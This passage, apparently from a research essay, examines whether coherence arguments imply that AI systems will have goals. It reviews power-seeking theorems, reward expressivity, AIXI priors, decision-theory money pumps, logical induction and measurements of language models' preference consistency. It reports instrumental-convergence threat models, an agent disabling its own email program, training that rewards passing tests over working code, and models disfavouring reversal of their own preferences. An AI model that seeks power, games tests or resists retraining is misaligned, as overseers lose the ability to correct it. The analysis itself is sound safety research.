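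This is a much better argument than the one from money pumps, because it applies to exactly the systems that people worry about, those that can achieve difficult things in unfamiliar conditions. It also differs in relying mainly on the assumption that the system achieves difficult things, and someone who grants that has already granted a good deal of goal-directedness. The argument doesn't establish how far the goal extends. A system could plan a week of programming without wasting a step and be indifferent to everything that happens afterwards. To predict that its goals extend further, we would need evidence that skill at planning within a task tends to come with goals that last beyond the task.

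### What follows about power

Many fears about AI rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Shah points out that Omohundro's version starts by defining AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can prove about such a system without knowing its goals.

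Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he says he is sceptical of the exploitability argument for this. He represents our ignorance of the agent's utility function by drawing it at random. The draw mustn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any utility function in advance, and it must make it practically certain that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. An agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

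Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the first it can pick a holiday in Rome or Oslo, and behind the second it can pick Rome, Oslo or Paris. If it never likes two cities equally, the chance that Paris is its favourite is one in three, and then it takes the second door. Otherwise both doors are equally good and it tosses a coin. So it takes the second door with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more.

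If the better position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because it can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even run a small risk to reach that position. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the range this way. Survival usually does too, since an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information never narrows the range, because the agent can ignore it.

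Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and here Tarsney proves a negative result. Suppose one position lets the agent rule out one of the three cities and then leaves the other two to a coin toss. Another lets it raise the chance of one city to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The expected utilities depend on how easy the agent is to please:

| Agent | Rule out one city | Favour one city |
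|---|---|---|
| Likes two cities (utility 1), dislikes one (0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes one city (1), dislikes two (0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The first agent wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, and the second wants the power to promote the best. So no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose.

The prediction is firmer for an agent that has a chance to gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Under nearly every utility function, such an agent does better by trying to gain that power, unless it already expects something almost as good or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. How much we can predict therefore depends on whether AI systems will get such a chance. Tarsney thinks the result may be of little use for predicting agents' behaviour in a world like the present one, where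 even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, but he also considers agents that care about their own actions, as the twitching robot can be said to do. Such an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it would refuse power whatever the benefits, so we could no longer be certain of what it would choose. But if we know nothing about its preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, and Tarsney suspects that the tendency towards power would remain on balance.

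### Whether a useful thing will be pursued

Nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The conclusion that AI will disempower humanity requires a third and much stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

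Thorstad applies this to a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. The theorem concerns all the ways of rearranging any given set of rewards among the states an agent can reach. If one choice leaves more options open than another, it is the best choice under at least as many of these arrangements as the other. Being shut down leaves no options open, so the theorem appears to show that most agents will avoid it.

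Thorstad objects that the number of swaps doesn't measure how easily an agent could have had the swapped values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Similarly, an AI system that learns its values from a reasonable training process may be unlikely to end up with most of the alternatives.

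He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The theorem implies that most agents would then choose to enter the network. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to avoid. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states was never a good way to predict what agents do.

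Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models have too much moral understanding for their goals to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with good reasons. This shows the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked it to judge its plan.

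Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and Thorstad's main objection is that someone needs to show this or explain what training will produce instead. They may differ about where the burden of proof lies. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

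### Other reasons to expect goals

Bales recommends that researchers focus less on formal models of how advanced AI will make decisions and more on what goals, if any, it will have. Some reasons to expect it to have goals don't depend on money pumps. The simplest is that people will pay for systems that pursue goals. As Tarsney observes, a language model isn't very agentic on its own, but developers can build it into a larger system that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan, carries it out and revises it when something goes wrong. A system that does this well can replace human labour, so companies have a strong reason to build it whether or not it satisfies the axioms.

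Training on long tasks is another reason to expect goal-directed behaviour within a task. Suppose a developer rewards a system only if a program passes its tests after several hundred steps of work. The obstacles differ each time, so a fixed list of actions will usually fail, and training will strengthen whatever keeps the work moving towards a pass. The resulting goal, though, may be to pass the tests rather than to write a program that works. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in an environment full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. It was pursuing something across different circumstances, though not what its designers wanted. He is right that this system was very simple, so the example shows that training can produce an unintended goal, but not how often this will happen in advanced systems.

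The AI agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in 2026 were inconsistently goal-directed. Unlike the twitching robot, the agent that disabled its own email program chose a means to an end, and a drastic one, but it didn't check that it had worked. Because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, the study is better evidence of how an agent's pursuit of a goal can break down than of how often it succeeds.

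## What a specific formal model adds

To model AI agents mathematically, researchers need to specify not only a utility function but also how an agent's utility builds up over time, what it believes at the start, how it predicts the results of its own actions, and how much it can compute. The four axioms leave all of this open. Suppose two trading programs both maximise expected utility and never accept a sure loss. Their utility might still depend on different things, such as the balance at the end of the year or the lowest balance during it, and they might start with different beliefs about whether shares will rise or fall. So even if the exploitability argument succeeded, it wouldn't establish which model fits advanced AI.

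### Rewards that add up over time

A reinforcement learning system receives a reward after each step and learns to make the total as large as possible. Most models give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ, the total is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts as 8.1. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Researchers usually also assume that the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience.

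Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for this to be true. They applied the four axioms to lotteries over histories, which gives every history a utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds to the history so far. These rewards add up correctly, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth axiom. Let A and B be two ways things could continue, and let *t* be a step that comes before either of them. The axiom requires that

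*u*(*t*, then A) − *u*(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but can't reverse it. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with some such discount, represents them.

A diner who wants variety violates the fifth axiom. She prefers Indian food for dinner if she had Italian for lunch, and Italian if she had Indian. Suppose we try to give each lunch a reward *L* and each dinner a reward *D* that doesn't depend on lunch. The two varied days together score

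[*L*(Italian) + *D*(Indian)] + [*L*(Indian) + *D*(Italian)]

The scores of the two days without variety contain the same four terms as those of the two varied days, so each pair adds up to the same total. The varied days therefore can't both score higher than the other two. Discounting dinner makes no difference, because it changes both totals equally.

Yet nobody can money-pump this diner, because she ranks whole days by a single utility function, which gives 1 to a varied day and 0 to any other. Eating lunch doesn't change this ranking, so after lunch she will pay to change her dinner only if the change raises the utility of her whole day.

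Her problem has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where an agent with two states and two actions has to take each action in exactly one state. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. If the robot's state records only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in every situation) better than all the others. A designer can often solve this by recording more in the state, such as the robot's last move or the diner's lunch, but must first know what to record.

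Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments and checked whether some reward would make exactly the policies in each set best. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So a reward function that perfectly describes an AI system's behaviour where its developers tested it may not describe the same task elsewhere.

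Some goals that don't fit the model do leave the agent worse off. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high total but dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total, and no Markov reward expresses this preference unless the state records the first result. But the steady plan is dominated, since it never yields more than always choosing 1 and sometimes yields less. An argument from dominated strategies therefore works against this agent, but only because the agent penalises variance. The diner also needs a memory but has no such penalty.

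Limits on averages cause a different problem, because goals with such constraints can violate independence. Suppose a delivery program maximises its earnings as long as its average emissions stay within 10 kg a trip. Route A earns £10 and emits 10 kg, while route B earns £30 and emits 12 kg, so the program prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss may replace either route with a third, which earns £5 and emits 6 kg. The mixture with A averages £7.50 and 8 kg, and the mixture with B averages £17.50 and 9 kg. Both are within the limit, so the program now prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show this violation. As with the Allais choices, the program can avoid a sure loss by making its plan before the toss and keeping to it.

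*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does, such as exploring a building while always being able to get back to the entrance. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis also rules out goals that can't be compared with one another. The agents with several utility functions that Petersen proved safe from sure loss have such goals.

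### AIXI and its prior

A model of a learning agent also has to specify what the agent believes before it learns anything. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent in an unknown environment, starts with a universal prior. This prior gives some credence to every environment that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. An environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so one that needs 10 bits gets eight times the weight of one that needs 13. AIXI updates these credences as it observes the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward, a procedure that no computer could carry out exactly.

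Avoiding Dutch books doesn't require a universal prior. A farm-management program that considers only three possible weather patterns and gives them credences that add up to 1 is as safe from a bookmaker as AIXI is, even if it is badly wrong about the weather.

Hutter also used Pareto optimality, a condition closer to the exploitability argument. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal and calls this a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Pareto optimality is the same as being undominated, except that policies are compared across environments instead of states of the weather.

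Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose one program always presses the left button, and a cleverer program earns more in some environment. At some point in that environment, the cleverer program first presses the right button. A second environment can be identical up to that moment, then pay 1 at every later step if the agent pressed left and 0 if it pressed right. The cleverer program does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the other. We can construct such an environment, which Leike and Hutter call a "buddy environment", for any policy and any challenger, so Pareto optimality rules out no policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, proves the same for another class of environments.

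A preference for simplicity wouldn't exclude buddy environments, however absurd they seem, because the one in the proof needs only a finite number of states. A forecaster could instead consider only the environments that an AI system is likely to encounter, and non-dominance might then rule out a good deal. But the forecast would depend on that choice of environments, which needs evidence of its own.

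Even a universal prior leaves AIXI's behaviour largely undetermined, because it weights environments by program length, which depends on the programming language. This matters little for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose. The prior gives much of its weight to an environment in which departing from that policy brings a reward of 0 forever.

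Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI gives this threat a credence of 10/11. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI will obey as long as it expects at least 0.1 from obeying. While it obeys, it sees what it would see if there were no threat, so it never learns that the threat is false. In a guessing game that pays 1 for each correct bit, such a prior can make AIXI guess right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

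This agent maximises expected utility and has a universal prior, but nobody would call it intelligent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of language. Forcing the agent to explore would eventually correct a bad prior, but the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Choosing when others can predict the choice

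To calculate an option's expected utility, an agent needs the probability of each outcome given that option, and decision theorists disagree about what "given" means. In evidential decision theory, the agent asks how likely the outcome would be if it learned it was going to take the option. In causal decision theory, it considers only what taking the option would bring about. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats these theories as competing methods of calculating expected utility, so an agent can maximise expected utility under either.

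Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from the closed box alone and $11,000 from both, so it takes only the closed box. A causal agent takes both because, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the prediction has already been made and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

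*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an analogy that causal theorists often use to support this. Suppose a lesion causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be pointless, because it wouldn't remove the lesion. In the same way, leaving the $1,000 behind can't put money in the closed box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a sale in which this reasoning costs the agent money. A buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since he can't buy both boxes, at least one must contain $3. His credences that the left box is full and that the right box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so he gives at least one of them a credence of 1/2 or more. He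 can't change what is inside, so that box seems to be worth at least $1.50, and he buys it. But a box he buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so his average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential buyer uses the 25% figure from the start and refuses.

The causal buyer loses on average but not every time, because he makes $2 one time in four. Oesterheld and Conitzer get a sure loss by adding an earlier offer. The seller predicts his choice on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her 20 cents to cancel it. He foresees that he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also lists a money pump among the weaknesses of causal decision theory.

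If the buyer can choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, he gets a full box at least half the time and makes at least 50 cents on average. The case therefore works only if he can't randomise or if the seller can penalise him for it.

A causal theorist can also argue that the buyer should think again before he pays. If he settles on the left box, that is evidence that the left box is empty, so he should switch to the right one, but the same reasoning then applies to that box. If he decides to refuse, that is evidence that both boxes are full. Whatever he decides, he then has a reason to change his mind. One could conclude that the situation is unstable and that the theory isn't at fault. That may defend causal theory as an account of rational choice, but a machine that ended up buying would still lose an average of 25 cents per purchase.

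A forecast also depends on when the machine can change its own design. *Achilles Heels* notes that a causal agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite its source code to stop following causal theory, but would take both boxes if it faced the problem before doing so. Exploitation might therefore push causal agents towards another theory, but only for choices they expect others to predict.

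Evidential agents have problems too, including one the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described in *No Regrets* (2008). The Yankees beat the Red Sox in nine games out of ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before Mary chooses her bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she learns that she will win, betting on the Red Sox wins her more, and if she learns that she will lose, it loses her less. As an evidential agent, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. She would make an average of 70 cents a game by always betting on the Yankees.

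A bookmaker can turn this into a sure loss by offering to keep the predictor quiet for 10 cents. Mary knows that without the news she will bet on the Yankees, so she pays. She could have made the same bet without paying by ignoring the news. An evidential theorist can reply that once Mary knows she will lose, a bet on the Yankees will cost her $2, so it makes no sense to choose it. This is much like the causal theorist's defence that the boxes are already full or empty. In an earlier paper, Conitzer (2015) constructed a Dutch book against evidential agents who lose their memory between bets.

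*Functional Decision Theory* proposes a third method, in which the agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have run. Like the updateless agent that pays the $100, such an agent can do well against predictors. But an agent doesn't always need this method to avoid sure loss. If nobody can predict an agent's choices, and those choices give no other evidence about hidden facts, causal and evidential agents choose alike and none of these schemes works on them.

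### Reasoners that run out of time

The models so far assume that the agent has worked out every consequence of what it knows. No real machine can do this. Suppose a program hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π and has a credence of 10% that it is a 7. The program will pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader with a faster computer can check the digit first and sell the ticket only if it is worthless. The program then loses 10 cents whatever the state of the world. To be completely safe from such bets, it would have to know every mathematical truth it was willing to bet on.

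*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces complete safety with a condition that a computer can meet. A reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement, revises its prices daily, and must buy or sell shares at those prices. Each share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

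For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that it makes 50 cents a day as long as the price stays the same, so a logical inductor has to raise the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can do this. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because the traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. Without that rule, a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because it would be true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at any other price.

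Several properties follow from the definition. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability. If a computer can efficiently list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high price when it comes up, often long before anyone has proved it. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, it learns to price the claim that a given digit is a 7 at about 10 cents. It also learns to predict its own prices, and treats its future prices as more accurate than its present ones.

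Logical induction is the most successful use of exploitability among these models, but it offers less protection than the exploitability argument implies. A logical inductor can still lose any finite amount while it learns, and no general method can calculate in advance how long it will take to recognise each theorem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimates of the computation needed for particular tasks and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

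A reasoner also does not have to be a logical inductor to avoid losing money. The traders can exploit bad prices only because the reasoner has to trade at them. A program that did not bet on mathematics would lose nothing to them, however poor its guesses were. Those guesses would harm it only where its work required acting on them, for example by relying on an encryption scheme that someone else could break.

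Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how a reasoner should decide what to think about, and what it should believe would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. An agent faces the second problem when it compares its options. If its program is deterministic, "this program outputs *refuse*" is a mathematical claim, and it is false if the program accepts. The agent still has to judge what would happen if it refused.

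*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) extends the approach from belief to choice by considering a long series of decisions. A hypothesis recommends options and predicts their rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they predict. Suppose an agent chooses each day between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 50 cents. When the agent tests this hypothesis, the tickets pay about 10 cents on average, so it learns to take the 15 cents without calculating any digits.

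An agent like this would also learn to refuse the two boxes if it faced the sale often enough. One hypothesis predicts a 50-cent profit from the left box, but buying that box loses 25 cents on average, provided that the seller predicts the agent's tests as well as she predicts its other purchases. The agent can learn this without choosing between causal and evidential decision theory. But the criterion applies to the whole series of decisions, not to any single one, so it offers little protection when the first mistake matters most.

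### Ideal models and plural ones

These models can still be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use, but they hope that designers will be able to relate practical systems to ideal ones that are known to behave well. They compare their theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which Hutter built AIXI. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, but his idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning.

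Precise models can also expose problems. The dogmatic prior shows that an agent with unlimited computing power can still fail because it never tests a false belief. Abel's tasks show that a goal may be impossible to express in the form a designer's training method uses. The two-box sale reveals a weakness in causal reasoning that a vaguer theory might have hidden. These discoveries justify studying the models whether or not any real system will resemble them, but not predicting that advanced AI will converge on one of them.

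The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees with Shah that the theorems don't imply goals, but concludes that they are the wrong setting for studying goals. There is a good case for her view, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't describe an environment that the agent has to learn about, or a limit on what it can compute. The theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish a system that pursues an aim through many obstacles from one that twitches. AIXI and bounded inductive rationality include learning, which makes them better settings for studying goals, although the answers depend on the prior or on the class of hypotheses.

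Bales favours pluralism, which means using different formal models for different systems and purposes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues defend a similar position in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that expected utility theory shouldn't be the default model of either people or machines, and that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of an assistant. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* likewise encourages researchers to be open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

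The drawback of pluralism is that a forecaster with many models to choose from can usually find one that gives the answer they expected. A company that wants to predict how its purchasing agent will behave could model it as a reward maximiser, a committee with several utility functions, or an assistant following rules. The company can find out which model fits only by testing the agent's choices, as in the tests of the system that buys steel.

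## Measuring the consistency of language models' preferences

Researchers usually study a language model's preferences by describing outcomes and asking it to choose, because models seldom leave a record of purchases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two statements, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B". They repeat the question and swap the order of the options, because many models favour an option for its position. They then calculate how often the model chooses each outcome, so a model might choose the parrot 73% of the time. Most of the tests below follow this method.

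### Fitting utilities to the answers

A fixed ranking would put the parrot at 100% or 0%, so it can't account for 73%. A random-utility model, the statistical tool that Mazeika and colleagues use, assumes instead that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the language model considers it. In the version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

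P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and property rights for AIs have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose the parrot 73% of the time.

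The researchers find the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed percentages, then use them to predict the model's usual choice for pairs held out from the fitting. The accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right. Cycles in the model's preferences lower the accuracy. If a model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no three means can predict all three choices, because A's mean would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

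### Larger models and fewer cycles

Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, over 500 outcomes. The larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, 25% of triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles.

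The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The researchers fitted a utility to a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", treating it as one more outcome, and compared this utility with the average utility of the two prizes. The difference shrank as models got larger, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances.

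The researchers also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They used twenty small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. Larger models' utilities for the starting states depended more closely on where those states were likely to lead. The effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

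The researchers also asked open questions, such as which one painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The two ways of asking therefore agreed fairly well, but the utilities leave up to 40% of the answers unexplained.

These results fit the conclusion of the exploitability argument, since the more capable models were closer to expected-utility maximisation. They can't test its first premise, which is about what happens to an agent that violates an axiom. They also give little support to the mechanism behind the second premise, because nobody showed that exploitation, or the wish to prevent it, had made the models more consistent. The larger models' utilities were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on overlapping collections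 of text.

Two further findings bear on the third premise, that knowing a system's utility function helps us predict what it will do. The first is that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and was more accurate for larger models. This goes beyond the as-if reading, although information can be present in a system without guiding its choices. The second is that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially their strong ones. Omohundro predicted that machines would guard their utility functions, but all these models did was express a preference when asked, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models resist retraining.

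### What a forced choice hides

None of this shows that the models' preferences are complete. A model has to answer "A" or "B" whether or not it can rank the two outcomes. If it picks each half the time, it may be indifferent or it may have a preferential gap, and the fitted means will be equal in either case.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have preferential gaps, but they measure completeness by how decisively a model answers. A model that must always choose can become more decisive without losing any gaps, for example by always taking the shorter description. To find a gap, a researcher must improve one option slightly, as in Thornley's ice-cream example. This matters for the first premise because Petersen's agents have gaps and still avoid sure losses. We can't determine from forced choices whether language models resemble those agents.

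### Improving an outcome step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the outcomes, though they were looking for intransitivity, not gaps. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and arranged seven versions of each on a "ladder" from least to most desirable. A ladder about freedom of speech, for example, might run from a country that jails its critics to one that protects them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and people and GPT-5.5 checked them.

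Each model then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model picks one version over a statement 12 times in 20, it should pick a better version over the same statement at least 12 times. Ajayi and colleagues measured how often the seven results rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder. The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a GLM-4.5 model that had been through only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

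When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model might prefer A+ to A and A to B, yet prefer B to A+, which is a cycle.

Not every failure is a cycle, though. A model that picks one version over the rival statement 19 times in 20 and a better version 18 times fails the test, but it still prefers both versions to the rival. A cycle requires the majority choice to change. The 59.5% therefore doesn't mean that two comparisons in five were intransitive. The test can also be too easy, because a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little on average from the bottom of the ladders to the top. The 59.5% still shows that a ranking can fit a fixed list of statements well but be less reliable for slightly different ones.

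Switching on reasoning, so that a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, usually helped:

| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Consistency did not increase with size within the GPT-5.4 family. The mid-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. This counts against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale, but it doesn't refute it. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a small model's consistency may come from a larger one.

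Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models' answers on religion and freedom reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training text.

### One noisy ranking or several

If that is right, it is a mistake to treat a model's inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 American cities (by population) and 50 isotopes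 (by half-life).

If the answers came from a single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item, the percentages would follow a rule. For example, a model that picks *x* over *y* 60% of the time and *y* over *z* 70% of the time would pick *x* over *z* at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more than sampling noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They still did so when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options the same.

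However, the rule depends on equal noise, and the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose *x* has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while *y* and *z* have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. The formula gives *x* over *y* 63% of the time, *y* over *z* 99% of the time, and *x* over *z* only 75% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the means form a single ranking, so some of the violations might be consistent with a single ranking.

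Unequal noise can't explain a cycle in a model's majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found at least one such cycle. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their alternative is a mixture of rankings, in which the model draws one of several rankings at random for each answer and follows it with some noise. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. The number of rankings needed varied greatly with the model and the subject. For the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five and Gemma 4 31B only one, but Gemma needed about three for jokes.

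These rankings can come from confusion about facts rather than from different values, so some apparent cycles in preference may too. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three rankings, even though there is a right answer. Denver, the 19th-largest American city, came third in two of them and 41st in the one that the model followed most often.

The mixture also affects whether anyone could exploit a cycle. Suppose a model draws equally often on three rankings like those of the directors Alice, Bob and Carol, so that its separate answers form a cycle by two to one. To exploit the cycle, a trader needs the model to accept three trades in a row. A model that drew a new ranking before each trade would accept all three 8 times in 27, but one that kept the same ranking throughout the conversation would refuse at least one, because each ranking is transitive. Chawla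 and colleagues asked about each pair separately, so their results don't show how a model would behave in a continuing negotiation, and the second premise needs evidence of that.

### Prices for someone else's preferences

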